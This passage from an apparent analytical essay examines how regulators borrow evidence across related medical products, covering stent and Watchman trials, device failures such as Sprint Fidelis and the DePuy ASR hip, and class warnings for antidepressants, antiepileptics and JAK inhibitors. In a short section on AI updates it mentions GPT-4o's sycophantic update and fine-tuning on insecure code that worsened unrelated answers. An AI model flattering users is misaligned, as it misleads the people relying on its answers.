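| XIENCE V USA, second phase | 6 of 169 | 3.6% |
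| Hospital registries | 21 of 261 | 8.0% |

A hierarchical model gave an overall estimate of 8.04%, with a 95% interval from 5.2% to 11.5%. The registry patients alone would give an interval of about 5.3% to 12.0%, and Abbott would still have met its target. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, the 949 earlier patients added about as much information as a few dozen new ones. The trials' rates varied more than threefold, so the model borrowed little from the earlier data.

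The shared brand name also makes the records look more comparable than they were. About 58% of the registry patients had unstable angina, compared with 27% in the trials, and the registries defined heart attacks differently. One registry lacked data on the exact outcome, so Abbott multiplied its count of a broader outcome by 0.826. The highest failure rate came from SPIRIT PRIME, which tested the newer XIENCE PRIME. That rate is based on 14 failures and may be due to chance, but an average for the family could also hide a worse version.

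### When the earlier data change the answer

In both stent applications, the new data were good enough on their own. Borrowing mattered much more for Rebyota, a *C. difficile* treatment for which FDA accepted an analysis combining phase 2 and phase 3 data.

The phase 3 trial treated 267 patients, 180 with Rebyota and 87 with a placebo. Treatment succeeded in about 71% of the Rebyota group and 62% of the placebo group. With a flat prior, those results give a probability of about 92% that Rebyota works better than placebo, below the required 97.5%. The combined analysis estimated success rates of 70.6% and 57.5%, and a 99.1% probability that Rebyota works better.

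A hierarchical model, rather than a fixed discount, determined how much to borrow. It mainly affected the placebo group, lowering its estimated success rate by about five percentage points. Placebo patients had done worse in phase 2, so borrowing their results made Rebyota look better by comparison. The company had also realigned the two studies' data to make them more comparable. FDA's decision was defensible, since the product was the same and the phase 3 results were in the same direction. But anyone who doubts that the two placebo groups were exchangeable has good reason to doubt the 99.1%.

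The Watchman heart implant is a less reassuring example. It seals off a pouch in the heart where clots can form, so that patients can avoid long-term blood thinners. Boston Scientific's labelling shows that the second trial, PREVAIL, borrowed data from the first, PROTECT AF, at half weight. In December 2013, an advisory panel voted 13 to 1 that the benefits outweighed the risks. Updated PREVAIL data then showed 13 ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked blood vessel) in the Watchman group and one in the control group. About twice as many patients received the implant as the control treatment, but if the risks were equal, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

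FDA called another panel in October 2014 and approved the device in March 2015, according to the agency's summary in Innolitics' *WATCHMAN LEFT ATRIAL APPENDAGE (LAA) CLOSURE TECHNOLOGY*. With a fixed discount, reviewers get no warning of a problem like this. The labelling now also reports results for PREVAIL patients alone, so doctors can see the new trial's findings without the borrowed data.

### Resemblance instead of new data

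Most devices reach the US market without any such calculation. The usual route for moderate-risk devices is *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show *substantial equivalence* to a device already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough. The predicate may itself have been cleared as substantially equivalent to an older device.

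High-risk devices such as defibrillators need full approval, which normally involves clinical trials. But once a device is approved, the manufacturer can apply to change it through a *supplement*, often without a new trial.

These routes lack the safeguards of formal borrowing. Nobody states a prior, chooses a discount or calculates how often an unsafe device would pass. More importantly, the new device may have no clinical data of its own, so reviewers would have no clinical results to check against the older device's record.

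**The Sprint Fidelis lead.** An implanted defibrillator uses a wire, called a lead, to sense the heartbeat and deliver a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2004, FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead through a supplement, based on laboratory tests and the record of earlier leads. It differed from its predecessor, Sprint Quattro, mainly in being thinner, which made it easier to thread through a vein.

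The thinner lead broke more often. A fracture could give a patient repeated, painful and unnecessary shocks, or stop the defibrillator from working when it was needed. Robert Hauser and other cardiologists at the Minneapolis Heart Institute noticed fractures among their own Fidelis patients and compared these patients with those who had the older lead. Medtronic stopped selling Fidelis in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them worldwide. Removing a lead is risky, so many patients had to keep one that they knew might break.

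A small trial would probably have missed the Fidelis lead's higher failure rate. When sales stopped, Medtronic's figures suggested that about 2.3% of Fidelis leads failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% of Quattro leads. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would have needed to follow about 1,260 patients with each lead for 30 months. This would have delayed the new lead by years, so close monitoring of the first few thousand patients was probably the more realistic protection.

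**The DePuy ASR hip.** DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, first sold the ASR outside the United States as a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The ASR XL combined the same kind of metal cup with a large metal head on a conventional stem. FDA cleared it in 2005 through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial.

The cup was shallower than most, so the head could press against its rim and wear off cobalt and chromium particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue. The Australian joint registry, which records hip replacements and repeat operations across the country, recorded an unusually high rate of repeat surgery. DePuy withdrew the hip there in 2009. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales found that about 12% of ASR resurfacing implants and 13% of ASR XL hips had needed repeat surgery within five years. The UK benchmark at the time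 was 10% within ten years. DePuy recalled both products worldwide that August. About 93,000 people had received one by then.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because too many failed. This resembles the bio-creep described earlier, except that most links lacked even a trial with a margin. A manufacturer could argue that each device was much like the one before it, even though the chain included very different designs. The early hips' poor record should also have counted as evidence against the new one.

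### Does "minor" mean anything for an AI model?

In the stent cases, the physical mechanism determined whether a change was minor. Xpedition and Alpine changed the delivery system, which the doctor removes from the body after placing the stent. A new catheter could affect how well the doctor positions the stent, but not how the drug coating behaves six months later. Orsiro's new coating was a more serious change, but engineers could measure drug release, an intermediate step, and compare it with release from the old coating.

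For AI, the closest equivalent to a new catheter is a change outside the model's weights, such as adding a filter that can only block replies or redesigning the app's menus. If the weights, instructions and tools stay the same, the possible effects are fairly easy to list, although users may react to the change.

Training, by contrast, can adjust weights throughout the model. The same weights help to produce answers about cooking, code and medicine, which is why training on insecure code could worsen GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions. The closest medical comparison is a drug that circulates through the whole body, which FDA contrasted with devices. AI developers also have no established equivalent of the drug-release test, which would be an internal measurement that reliably predicts how often a model will cause harm in use. For most harms, then, a training update doesn't meet the condition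 that made FDA comfortable with borrowing between devices, even if the developer believes the update is small.

The Fidelis and ASR failures suggest that even meeting this condition isn't enough. Both began in the part that the designers had changed or adapted, and both risks were foreseeable: a thinner wire can break and a metal joint can wear. But the risks were larger than the evidence before sale suggested. Someone assessing a training update faces the same problem and may also fail to anticipate the kind of harm that occurs.

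AI developers have some advantages over device makers. They can run a new version thousands of times before release, whereas Medtronic couldn't reproduce years of heartbeats in real patients in a week. They can also withdraw a hosted model quickly, without the surgery needed to remove an implanted device. OpenAI, for example, began undoing GPT-4o's sycophantic update within days. Quick withdrawal makes it more reasonable to release a version on partial evidence when the possible harm is mild and reversible. It helps much less if a model has already given someone a working cyberattack, or if the developer has published the weights.

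The developer also has to notice the problem, because for most AI services only the developer has records that link a version to its outcomes, and users may not know which version answered them. With both Fidelis and the ASR, people outside the company could see which product each patient had received and what happened afterwards. An independent body could detect problems with AI versions, as the joint registries did with hip implants, if developers attached an exact version identifier to every incident report and published how much each version was used.

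## Pooling across a drug class to find a harm: antidepressants and youth suicidality

Pooling trials across a drug class can reveal a harm that is too rare to show up clearly in any one drug's trials. In 2004, the FDA combined 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants and concluded that the drugs increased suicidal thinking and behaviour (*suicidality*) in children and adolescents. It then ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind it can require, on every antidepressant. This class warning applied even to drugs whose own trials had shown no sign of the problem and to drugs that nobody had tested in children.

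### Why no single trial could settle it

In 1991, an FDA committee considered whether fluoxetine (Prozac) increased the risk of suicide and found no clear evidence that it did. Several trials of paroxetine (Paxil) in young people raised the same concern in 2003, as Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009) recount in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*. The FDA then asked every manufacturer that had sponsored antidepressant trials in children or adolescents to search its records for suicidal thoughts and acts.

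The individual trials were far too small to show whether the drugs raised the risk of suicidality. They had about 190 patients each, or 4,582 in total. If a drug raises the risk from 2% to 4%, a trial needs about 1,140 patients on the drug and as many on placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With those risks, a trial of 190 patients would have, on average, about four events on the drug and two on placebo, a difference that chance alone often produces.

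Only one trial found a statistically significant increase in suicidality by itself, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Explain Route To Antidepressant Warnings* (2006). In that trial, the government-funded Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, patients on fluoxetine were 4.62 times as likely to have a suicidal event. The estimate was very imprecise. Kaizar's thesis proposal, *Combining Information from Diverse Sources* (2005), gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.04 to 23.5.

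### Reclassifying the events blind

Researchers ran these trials mainly to learn whether the drugs relieved depression and other disorders. Trial staff recorded suicidal events in their own words among the ordinary side effects, and different companies coded similar events differently.

Andrew Mosholder, an epidemiologist at FDA, had already analysed 22 of the trials, with 4,250 patients, and found nearly double the risk of suicidality on antidepressants. MDedge reports that FDA officials cancelled his testimony at a hearing in February 2004 because doctors had historically blamed suicidality on depression and not on the drugs. FDA hired specialists at Columbia University to reclassify the events. In March, before the specialists had finished, FDA asked manufacturers to add a warning that doctors should monitor patients closely.

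The Columbia team read accounts of the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. They sorted the events into suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury with unknown intent, and injuries with too little information to classify. FDA's main outcome combined the first three.

Stone and colleagues describe the same approach in more detail for FDA's later review of adult trials. Companies searched their databases for strings such as "overdos-", "cut" and "gas", then removed false matches like "epigastric pain", which contains "gas". They wrote an account of each remaining event and deleted anything that might reveal the treatment. Three trained people rated each account independently. If they disagreed, a fourth led a discussion, and any event they still couldn't agree on was classed as indeterminate.

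Blinding matters because many events are ambiguous. A rater who suspects the drug might call a cut wrist a suicide attempt in a patient who took it and an accident in one who didn't. Blinded raters still make mistakes, but they should make them equally often in both groups, so these errors usually shrink a real effect rather than create a false one. For example, if the true rates are 4% and 2%, and raters mistake accidents for suicidal acts in another 1% of each group, the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.67. Evaluators who pool AI incidents across versions can likewise blind their graders by removing the version's name from each record.

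The choice of outcome affected the result even more. In 17 of the trials, patients had also completed a depression scale with a question about suicidal thoughts. Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, the FDA scientists who published the analysis in 2006, found no increase on that measure. The risk ratio was 0.92 for worsening suicidality and 0.93 for new suicidality. According to Psychiatric News, they could not explain why the event reports showed an increase when the scales did not.

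The psychologist Glen Spielmans told The Carlat Report that the FDA and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes Paxil, consider a single question on such a scale a poor measure of suicide risk. A questionnaire at a scheduled visit could also miss a brief crisis between visits. But reported events may also be biased, because patients who see a doctor about side effects have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. An analyst who pooled only the scales would have found no harm in these trials.

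### What the pooled trials showed

FDA did not simply add up everyone on a drug and compare them with everyone on placebo. If one trial had unusually ill patients and gave most of them the drug, a simple total would blame the drug for their illness. FDA instead compared the two groups within each trial and averaged the comparisons. One of its methods, known as *Mantel-Haenszel*, gives the pooled risk ratio as

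RR = Σ(aᵢ × mᵢ/Nᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ × nᵢ/Nᵢ)

In trial i, which had Nᵢ patients in total, aᵢ of the nᵢ patients on the drug and cᵢ of the mᵢ on placebo had an event. An evaluator can likewise compare two AI versions within each test before averaging across tests.

The pooled risk ratio for all drugs and diagnoses was 1.95 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.98). For *SSRIs*, the group of antidepressants that includes Prozac and Paxil, the ratio in depression trials was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). Mosholder's estimate had therefore been about right, and the months of reclassification hardly changed it, but they removed the objection that it depended on how companies had labelled events.

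The boxed warning, reproduced in PsychiatryOnline's *Text of Black-Box Warning* (2004), gives the average risk of suicidality as 4% on antidepressants and 2% on placebo, and reports no suicides in the trials.

Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. Kaizar reports that only 1.9% of patients overall had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the drug and placebo groups were the same size, a ratio of 1.95 would mean about 2.5% on the drugs and 1.3% on placebo. Four trials, with 16% of the patients, had no events and so did not count towards FDA's ratio. Excluding their patients would raise the rates only to about 3.0% and 1.5%. The warning's figures presumably come from a different count of events or a different way of averaging the trials.

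The size of the absolute increase matters to a family weighing the drug's benefits. Hammad and colleagues expected one to three extra cases of suicidality per 100 patients treated. A larger analysis by Bridge and colleagues, *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (2007), found a smaller increase in young people with depression. Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports the estimate as about one percentage point (interval −0.1 to 2.0), or one extra case per 112 patients treated.

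### Why the warning covered every antidepressant

Results for individual drugs varied widely. Venlafaxine (Effexor) had a risk ratio of 8.84, while nefazodone and bupropion had no events. Hammad and colleagues warned that their analysis could not validly compare the drugs.

Three of the nine drugs listed in Kaizar's proposal had only one trial each. Bupropion was one of them, and its trial enrolled children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), not depression, so its clean record showed very little about how depressed teenagers would respond. Only venlafaxine showed a statistically significant increase, but testing nine drugs separately gives up to a 37% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold by luck.

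Two FDA advisory committees jointly reviewed the evidence in September 2004. They concluded that the increased risk applied to all nine drugs, and that a warning should cover every antidepressant, including those without controlled trials in children, because the data could not rule out the risk for any of them. They were less united on how prominent the warning should be, voting 15 to 8 for a boxed warning. FDA ordered the boxed warning in October, and manufacturers added it to labels early in 2005.

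Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* also describes the differences between drugs as too small to justify exempting any of them from the warning. Exempting the untested drugs could have been worse than labelling them, because doctors might have moved patients to the drugs with the least evidence.

Extending the warning to the older antidepressants required the largest inference. FDA's analysis included no tricyclics or monoamine oxidase inhibitors, but both groups received the warning. Kaizar describes a British study of prescription records that found no significant difference in youth suicide between tricyclics and three newer drugs. This finding gives some support to treating them alike, but suicides among young patients are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

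### What a hierarchical model changed

FDA's methods treated trials of different drugs and diagnoses as exchangeable. Kaizar and her colleagues reanalysed the same 24 trials with a hierarchical model that groups similar trials together. The lowest level counts events among patients on the drug and on placebo. When the trials are grouped by drug, the levels above it are

effect in a trial ~ Normal(effect of that drug, σ²)

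effect of a drug ~ Normal(average effect of antidepressants, τ²)

Each effect is the logarithm of an odds ratio. σ measures how much the effects differ between trials of the same drug, and τ measures how much they differ between drugs. Kaizar let σ vary from drug to drug. Because this model works directly with counts, it could also include the four trials without events.

Grouping the trials by drug hardly changed the overall result. The odds ratio was 2.13 (95% interval 1.37 to 3.39) with one common effect for all trials and 2.09 (1.17 to 3.60) when grouped by drug. The second interval is wider because it allows for differences between the drugs, but the probability that antidepressants increase suicidality was still 98.8%.

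The results for drugs with little data depend heavily on borrowing from the others. The model gave each of the nine drugs at least a 96% probability of increased risk, including nefazodone and bupropion, which had no events. The estimated τ was roughly 0.28 (τ² was about 0.08), close to the smaller value in the running example, so the model pulled drugs with little data strongly towards the average. The 96% for bupropion is therefore mostly a consequence of judging it exchangeable with the other eight, and anyone who rejects that judgement learns almost nothing about bupropion from the calculation. Even with borrowing, the 95% intervals for nefazodone, bupropion, mirtazapine and sertraline included the value for no effect.

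Kaizar also grouped the trials in other ways:

| Group of trials | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Probability of increased risk |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs | 2.14 (1.30 to 3.55) | 99.9% |
| Other newer antidepressants | 1.58 (0.35 to 3.65) | 85.0% |
| Patients with depression | 2.19 (1.29 to 3.64) | 99.6% |
| Patients with other diagnoses | 1.64 (0.56 to 3.38) | 87.4% |
| Nine weeks or longer | 2.25 (1.32 to 3.80) | 99.9% |
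| Eight weeks or shorter | 1.79 (0.83 to 3.38) | 94.0% |

Kaizar concluded that the evidence strongly supported FDA's finding for SSRIs and for children with depression, but not for other drugs or diagnoses. That describes the intervals fairly, but it is a poor reason to exempt the other drugs from the warning, because the trials don't show that they are safer. The most likely value for the other newer drugs is still an increase of more than half, and the upper end of their interval is slightly higher than that for SSRIs.

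Dividing the trials into two drug classes also left the analysis with almost no information about how much groups differ, although dividing them by the nine drugs gave a usable estimate of τ. Kaizar's estimate of τ² for the two classes was 5.0 (interval 0 to 20.4), and the interval for the overall odds ratio ran from 0.28 to 6.5.

The conclusions held when Kaizar tried other priors and when she left out any single trial, including the one with the significant result. Yet the published paper, *Do Antidepressants Cause Suicidality in Children?* (Kaizar, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2006), called the evidence for a causal link weak. In the same year, an FDA briefing document (FDA, 2006) described the pooled trials as "the first systematic demonstration of a causal link".

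FDA's description seems more accurate for suicidal thoughts and acts during the first weeks of treatment, because randomisation makes it unlikely that sicker patients explain a doubling across so many trials. The evidence is much weaker for suicide itself, because no suicides occurred in the trials, no trial lasted longer than 16 weeks, and most excluded young people already at high risk.

### An effect that depends on age

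The committees had also asked FDA to check adults. Stone and colleagues at the agency pooled 372 trials with 99,231 participants, more than 20 times as many as in the paediatric analysis. They recorded eight suicides, 134 other attempts, ten cases of preparation for suicide and 378 cases of suicidal thoughts alone.

Among the 77,207 adults with psychiatric disorders, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.83, so antidepressants seemed if anything to help. Dividing the results by age gave a very different picture:

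| Age | Odds ratio, thoughts or behaviour | Odds ratio, behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

An analyst who tries enough subgroups will eventually find one that looks harmed. Stone and colleagues reduced this risk by setting an order for their hypotheses, first all adults and then those under 25, the group most like the children in the earlier trials. The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour also fell fairly steadily with age, by 2.6% for each additional year. That pattern is hard to explain as a quirk of one age group or as a reporting bias.

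The average effect looked reassuring largely because most participants were 25 or older. Antidepressants added 5.34 cases per 1,000 patients under 25 and prevented 1.96 per 1,000 older patients. Patients under 25 made up just under 10% of participants. If they had made up 27%, the average effect would have been zero, and with a larger share it would have been harmful.

Among people under 25, the odds ratio was 2.30 for suicidal behaviour but only 1.19 for suicidal thoughts alone. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, criticise researchers for combining mild suicidal thoughts with attempts, because thoughts predict later suicide poorly. They are right that combining the two can hide the most serious risk. In this age group, it made the drugs look safer than the results for behaviour alone did.

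The adult data also weaken the case for limiting the warning to depression, which Kaizar's reanalysis might have suggested. The largest increase was in people under 25 with psychiatric disorders other than depression, whose odds ratio for suicidal behaviour was 4.82, although the interval ran from 1.08 to 21.4. Stone and colleagues suggest that antidepressants may have two separate effects, provoking suicidal thoughts or acts in some patients while relieving the depression that causes them in others. People without depression would then face the first effect and gain less from the second.

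Differences between drugs were less clear than differences between age groups. Tests across all the drugs and classes found no differences, but there was some sign of variation within one class, the SSRIs, where odds ratios ranged from 0.51 for sertraline to 2.44 for escitalopram.

On 13 December 2006, FDA's advisers voted 6 to 2 to extend the boxed warning to young adults. Every member who voted yes attached a caveat, according to *The Revised Warning for Antidepressants and Suicidality*. The committee worried that the warning might discourage treatment, and asked for the labels to explain that depression is a serious illness and a strong predictor of suicide. In May 2007, FDA announced the extension, which covered people aged 18 to 24. The new text added that trials had found no increase in suicidality among adults over 24 and a reduction among those aged 65 and over.

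### Did the warning cause harm?

Some researchers believe that the FDA's warnings frightened doctors and families away from treatment, and that more young people died as a result. A 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings, 11 of which met the review's standards for research design. Several of the 11 reported fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less antidepressant use. Dawson and Pies quote the review's finding of "marked increases in psychotropic drug poisonings and suicide deaths" after the warnings.

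The review also found little sign that the warning had led doctors to monitor young patients more closely, as FDA intended. Only one of the 11 studies examined monitoring, and it found no increase.

*Duty to Warn* (2020), by Spielmans and colleagues, rejects the claim that the warning led to more suicides, arguing that the trials justify the warning and that the studies blaming it are weak. One such study claimed that trials of fluoxetine had found no increased risk in young people. Spielmans told The Carlat Report that the study relied on one question from a depression scale, the kind of measure that had also missed the increase in FDA's own analysis. He added that antidepressant prescriptions fell among children with milder depression but not among those with severe depression. If the patients at greatest risk kept their treatment, the warning is less likely to have caused many deaths.

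That point is inconclusive, because prescription records for diagnosed patients leave out severely depressed teenagers who never received a diagnosis. But studies of national trends have a more basic problem. Many things besides the warning changed after 2004, and we can't tell from a rise in suicides across a population whether the people who died had gone without treatment because of the warning. Dawson and Pies prefer studies of individual patients for this reason when they assess the drugs, but it applies equally to the studies of the warning that they cite. Drug poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since they include some accidents and exclude attempts by other methods.

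The two sides partly answer different questions. Antidepressants could cause suicidal thoughts or acts in one young patient in 100 during the first weeks, and a warning about this could leave others untreated for an illness that sometimes kills. The evidence for the first effect is stronger and comes from randomised trials. The evidence for the second is good enough to take a fall in treatment seriously, but not to say how many deaths followed, if any. A regulator planning a class warning could make this easier to resolve by deciding beforehand how to measure whether the warning increases monitoring, as intended, or discourages treatment, and perhaps by introducing it at different times in different regions.

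### The warning in 2026

The US boxed warning was still in place in November 2026, when Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, compared it with Canada's in *Drug Safety Warnings* (2026). Since 2004, Canadian patients have received a warning that, unlike the US box, also mentions harm to others. Dawson and Pies criticise the US health secretary for telling Congress that the US box warns of "homicidal behavior".

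On 15 October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a new patient card and a more prominent, boxed warning in the leaflets that come with antidepressants. Patients and families had questioned whether the existing leaflets communicated the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour clearly enough, according to MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026). The regulator stresses that the risk is not new, and tells patients not to stop their medicine without first speaking to a health professional.

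The British measures apply to everyone who takes antidepressants, whereas the US warning of increased risk covers people under 25. The adult trials show no average increase in risk among older patients, but they can't rule out harm to some of them. If Stone and colleagues are right that the drugs have two opposing effects, an average effect near zero could include harm to some patients and benefit to others.

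## Deciding which products a class warning should cover

FDA put its antidepressant warning on drugs that nobody had tested in children, because it judged that they belonged to the same class as the tested ones. Such a judgement can rest on shared structure, mechanism or use, or on the harm itself. People who are allergic to one penicillin usually have to avoid the others, because the molecules share a core structure. Drugs that share a mechanism act on the same target in the body, while those that share a use treat the same condition, perhaps in different ways. An analyst can also group products that have already shown a harm, but that doesn't help predict which untested products will cause it, so a class warning needs some feature that people can check before the harm appears.

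### A shared mechanism: JAK inhibitors

JAK inhibitors treat rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases by blocking Janus kinases, enzymes involved in inflammation. In 2012, FDA approved the first of them for arthritis, tofacitinib (Xeljanz), and required its manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a large safety trial. The trial compared two doses of tofacitinib with TNF blockers, an older type of arthritis drug, in 4,362 patients aged 50 or older who had at least one risk factor for heart disease. It followed half of them for four years or more.

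The trial was meant to rule out a *hazard ratio* of 1.8, meaning that events happened 1.8 times as fast on tofacitinib, but it failed to do so for either main outcome. The hazard ratio was 1.33 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.94) for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) for cancer. Blood clots and deaths were also more common on tofacitinib.

FDA (2021) then required boxed warnings about these risks on tofacitinib and on two other arthritis drugs, baricitinib (Olumiant) and upadacitinib (Rinvoq). It also restricted all three to patients for whom TNF blockers had failed or caused intolerable side effects. FDA acknowledged that nobody had studied the other two drugs in a similar trial. It included them because they "share mechanisms of action" with tofacitinib and so may have similar risks.

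FDA based the warning's scope on what the drugs treat as well as how they work. It left out two other JAK inhibitors, Jakafi and Inrebic, because they treat blood disorders and need different warnings. European regulators set a similar boundary in 2022, extending findings from a trial of one drug in one disease to five drugs and seven inflammatory diseases. EMA also had preliminary results from an observational study of baricitinib. Its safety committee advised doctors to use the drugs in smokers, people over 65 and others at high risk only if no suitable alternative existed.

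In June 2026, researchers presented the first large test of whether extending the class warning to baricitinib was right. They pooled two FDA-required trials with a total of 3,640 arthritis patients at raised risk of blood clots. The rate of clots on baricitinib was 1.61 times the rate on TNF blockers (0.97 to 2.66), according to Rheum Live's *Baricitinib Misses VTE Noninferiority vs TNFi in High-Risk RA* (2026). The hazard ratio was 1.06 (0.64 to 1.76) for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and 1.27 (0.85 to 1.89) for cancer.

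The cardiovascular results for baricitinib and tofacitinib are compatible, although *JAKi safety rethink after critical baricitinib study* describes the signal as absent for baricitinib and contrasts the drug's results with tofacitinib's. Dividing tofacitinib's cardiovascular hazard ratio by baricitinib's gives 1.25, with an interval of about 0.67 to 2.36, so chance could easily explain the difference. For cancer, baricitinib's own result is inconclusive, but averaging the two drugs' results, weighted by precision, still shows an increase for the pair (hazard ratio about 1.39, interval 1.07 to 1.80).

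*Increased VTE Risk with Baricitinib* (Cush, 2026) calls baricitinib non-inferior to TNF blockers for cancer, but the upper limit of 1.89 exceeds the trials' non-inferiority margin of 1.8. The evidence so far supports FDA's extension of the warning for clots but is inconclusive for heart disease and cancer.

FDA has treated deucravacitinib (Sotyktu) differently. This psoriasis drug blocks TYK2, another enzyme in the Janus kinase family, but has no boxed warning. Instead, the drug's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) describes the tofacitinib findings and states that it is not known whether they apply to deucravacitinib. In June 2026, FDA approved an addition to the label about dangerously low blood sugar, which has occurred in patients with diabetes after they started JAK inhibitors. This is a useful middle course for a product at the edge of a class because doctors learn about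 the risk and how uncertain it is.

### A shared use: antiepileptic drugs

FDA treated antiepileptic drugs as one class, although they act on the nervous system in different ways and doctors also prescribe many of them for pain, migraine or bipolar disorder. Its *Statistical Review and Evaluation Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (2008) pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs, with 27,863 patients on a drug and 16,029 on placebo. The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.80 (1.24 to 2.66), and there was about one extra case for every 530 patients treated. Four patients died by suicide, all of them on a drug.

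Only 142 patients had an event, so the results for single drugs were very imprecise:

| Drug | Patients | Events on drug / placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topiramate | 11,713 | 40 / 8 | 2.53 (1.21 to 5.85) |
| Lamotrigine | 4,935 | 27 / 11 | 2.08 (1.03 to 4.40) |
| Pregabalin | 10,326 | 7 / 2 | 1.88 (0.41 to 13.58) |
| Gabapentin | 4,932 | 2 / 1 | 1.57 (0.12 to 47.66) |
| Divalproex | 2,319 | 11 / 9 | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.84) |
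| Carbamazepine | 502 | 2 / 3 | 0.65 (0.08 to 4.42) |
| Felbamate | 340 | 0 / 0 | none |

A common way to check whether results vary more than chance allows is *Cochran's Q*:

Q = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / sᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the log odds ratio for drug i, sᵢ² is its sampling variance, and x̄ is the average weighted by 1/sᵢ². If k drugs all have the same true effect, Q should be about k − 1. Nine of the 11 drugs have a finite odds ratio, and their published intervals give a Q of roughly 5.9, so the estimates varied slightly less than the 8 or so expected from chance alone.

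That is weak evidence that the drugs are alike. If the true log odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of drugs would differ from the typical odds ratio by a factor of more than 1.65, yet Q would average about 12, still short of the 15.5 needed for statistical significance. FDA tested for variation among the trials rather than the drugs and also found no sign of it (p = 0.735). Its reviewers had expected the test to have little power and warned against reading the result as proof that the trials were consistent.

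Grouping the drugs by mechanism didn't isolate the risk either. The odds ratio was 2.08 for drugs that block sodium channels and 1.33 for the rest, with widely overlapping intervals. Topiramate accounted for a third of all events and belonged to all three mechanism groups that FDA compared, so those comparisons had little chance of separating one mechanism from another. The sharpest contrast was between trial locations, with an odds ratio of 1.38 in North America and 4.53 elsewhere. Chance would produce a gap like that about 3% of the time, so finding one among so many subgroups is not surprising.

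The estimate was sensitive to late data. Lamotrigine's manufacturer submitted three more trials, in which eight of the nine patients with events were on placebo, along with four missed events from earlier trials. Including these would have lowered lamotrigine's odds ratio from 2.08 to 1.32 and the overall odds ratio from 1.80 to 1.55 (1.09 to 2.21). FDA reported this but kept its main analysis unchanged, because it had told all the companies to leave out unfinished trials and didn't know which trials the others had completed since. That was the right choice, because the pooled estimate is biased if one company can add favourable late results while the others have followed the original rule.

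FDA supported a broad warning in *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2008) by reasoning that if drugs that work in different ways show a similar increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, the risk probably applies to all antiepileptics. This is reasonable if each drug's results clearly show an increase, but only two of the 11 drugs' results did.

Pfizer asked FDA to exempt pregabalin and gabapentin, although neither had the best record, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Committees Advise Against Black-Box Warning on Antiepileptics*. In July 2008, FDA's advisers voted 18 to 3 to apply the finding of suicide risk to all 11 drugs. They voted 15 to 5 to extend it to antiepileptics without trial data, and some members supported this because they feared that doctors would otherwise switch patients to older drugs that were no safer. The advisers also voted 14 to 4 against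 a boxed warning. Psychiatric News' *FDA Orders Suicide Risk Warning on Epilepsy Drug Labels* (2009) reported that FDA ordered an ordinary warning on 21 drugs. FDA's *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2009) exempted antiepileptics approved only for short-term use.

Critics have since argued that newer drugs don't belong under the warning. Klein, Devinsky and colleagues (2021) pooled epilepsy trials of five of these drugs in *Suicidality Risk of Newer Antiseizure Medications*. Suicidal thoughts occurred in 12 of 4,000 patients on the drugs and 7 of 1,996 on placebo. Three patients on the drugs attempted suicide, and none on placebo did. Klein and colleagues concluded that there was no current evidence to merit a class warning for these five.

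But a simple comparison of those totals gives an odds ratio for suicidal thoughts of 0.86, with an interval from about 0.34 to 2.2, so the trials can't exclude the increase that FDA found. If the five drugs carried FDA's estimated risk, a comparison of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* makes a similar mistake by describing carbamazepine and valproic acid (the active substance in divalproex) as protective, since the intervals for both include a substantial increase in risk.

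### A warning withdrawn: GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. When FDA approved three of them for weight loss, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, their labels included a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The warning came from reports about various older weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes had no such warning, so whether a product carried it again depended on the product's approved use.

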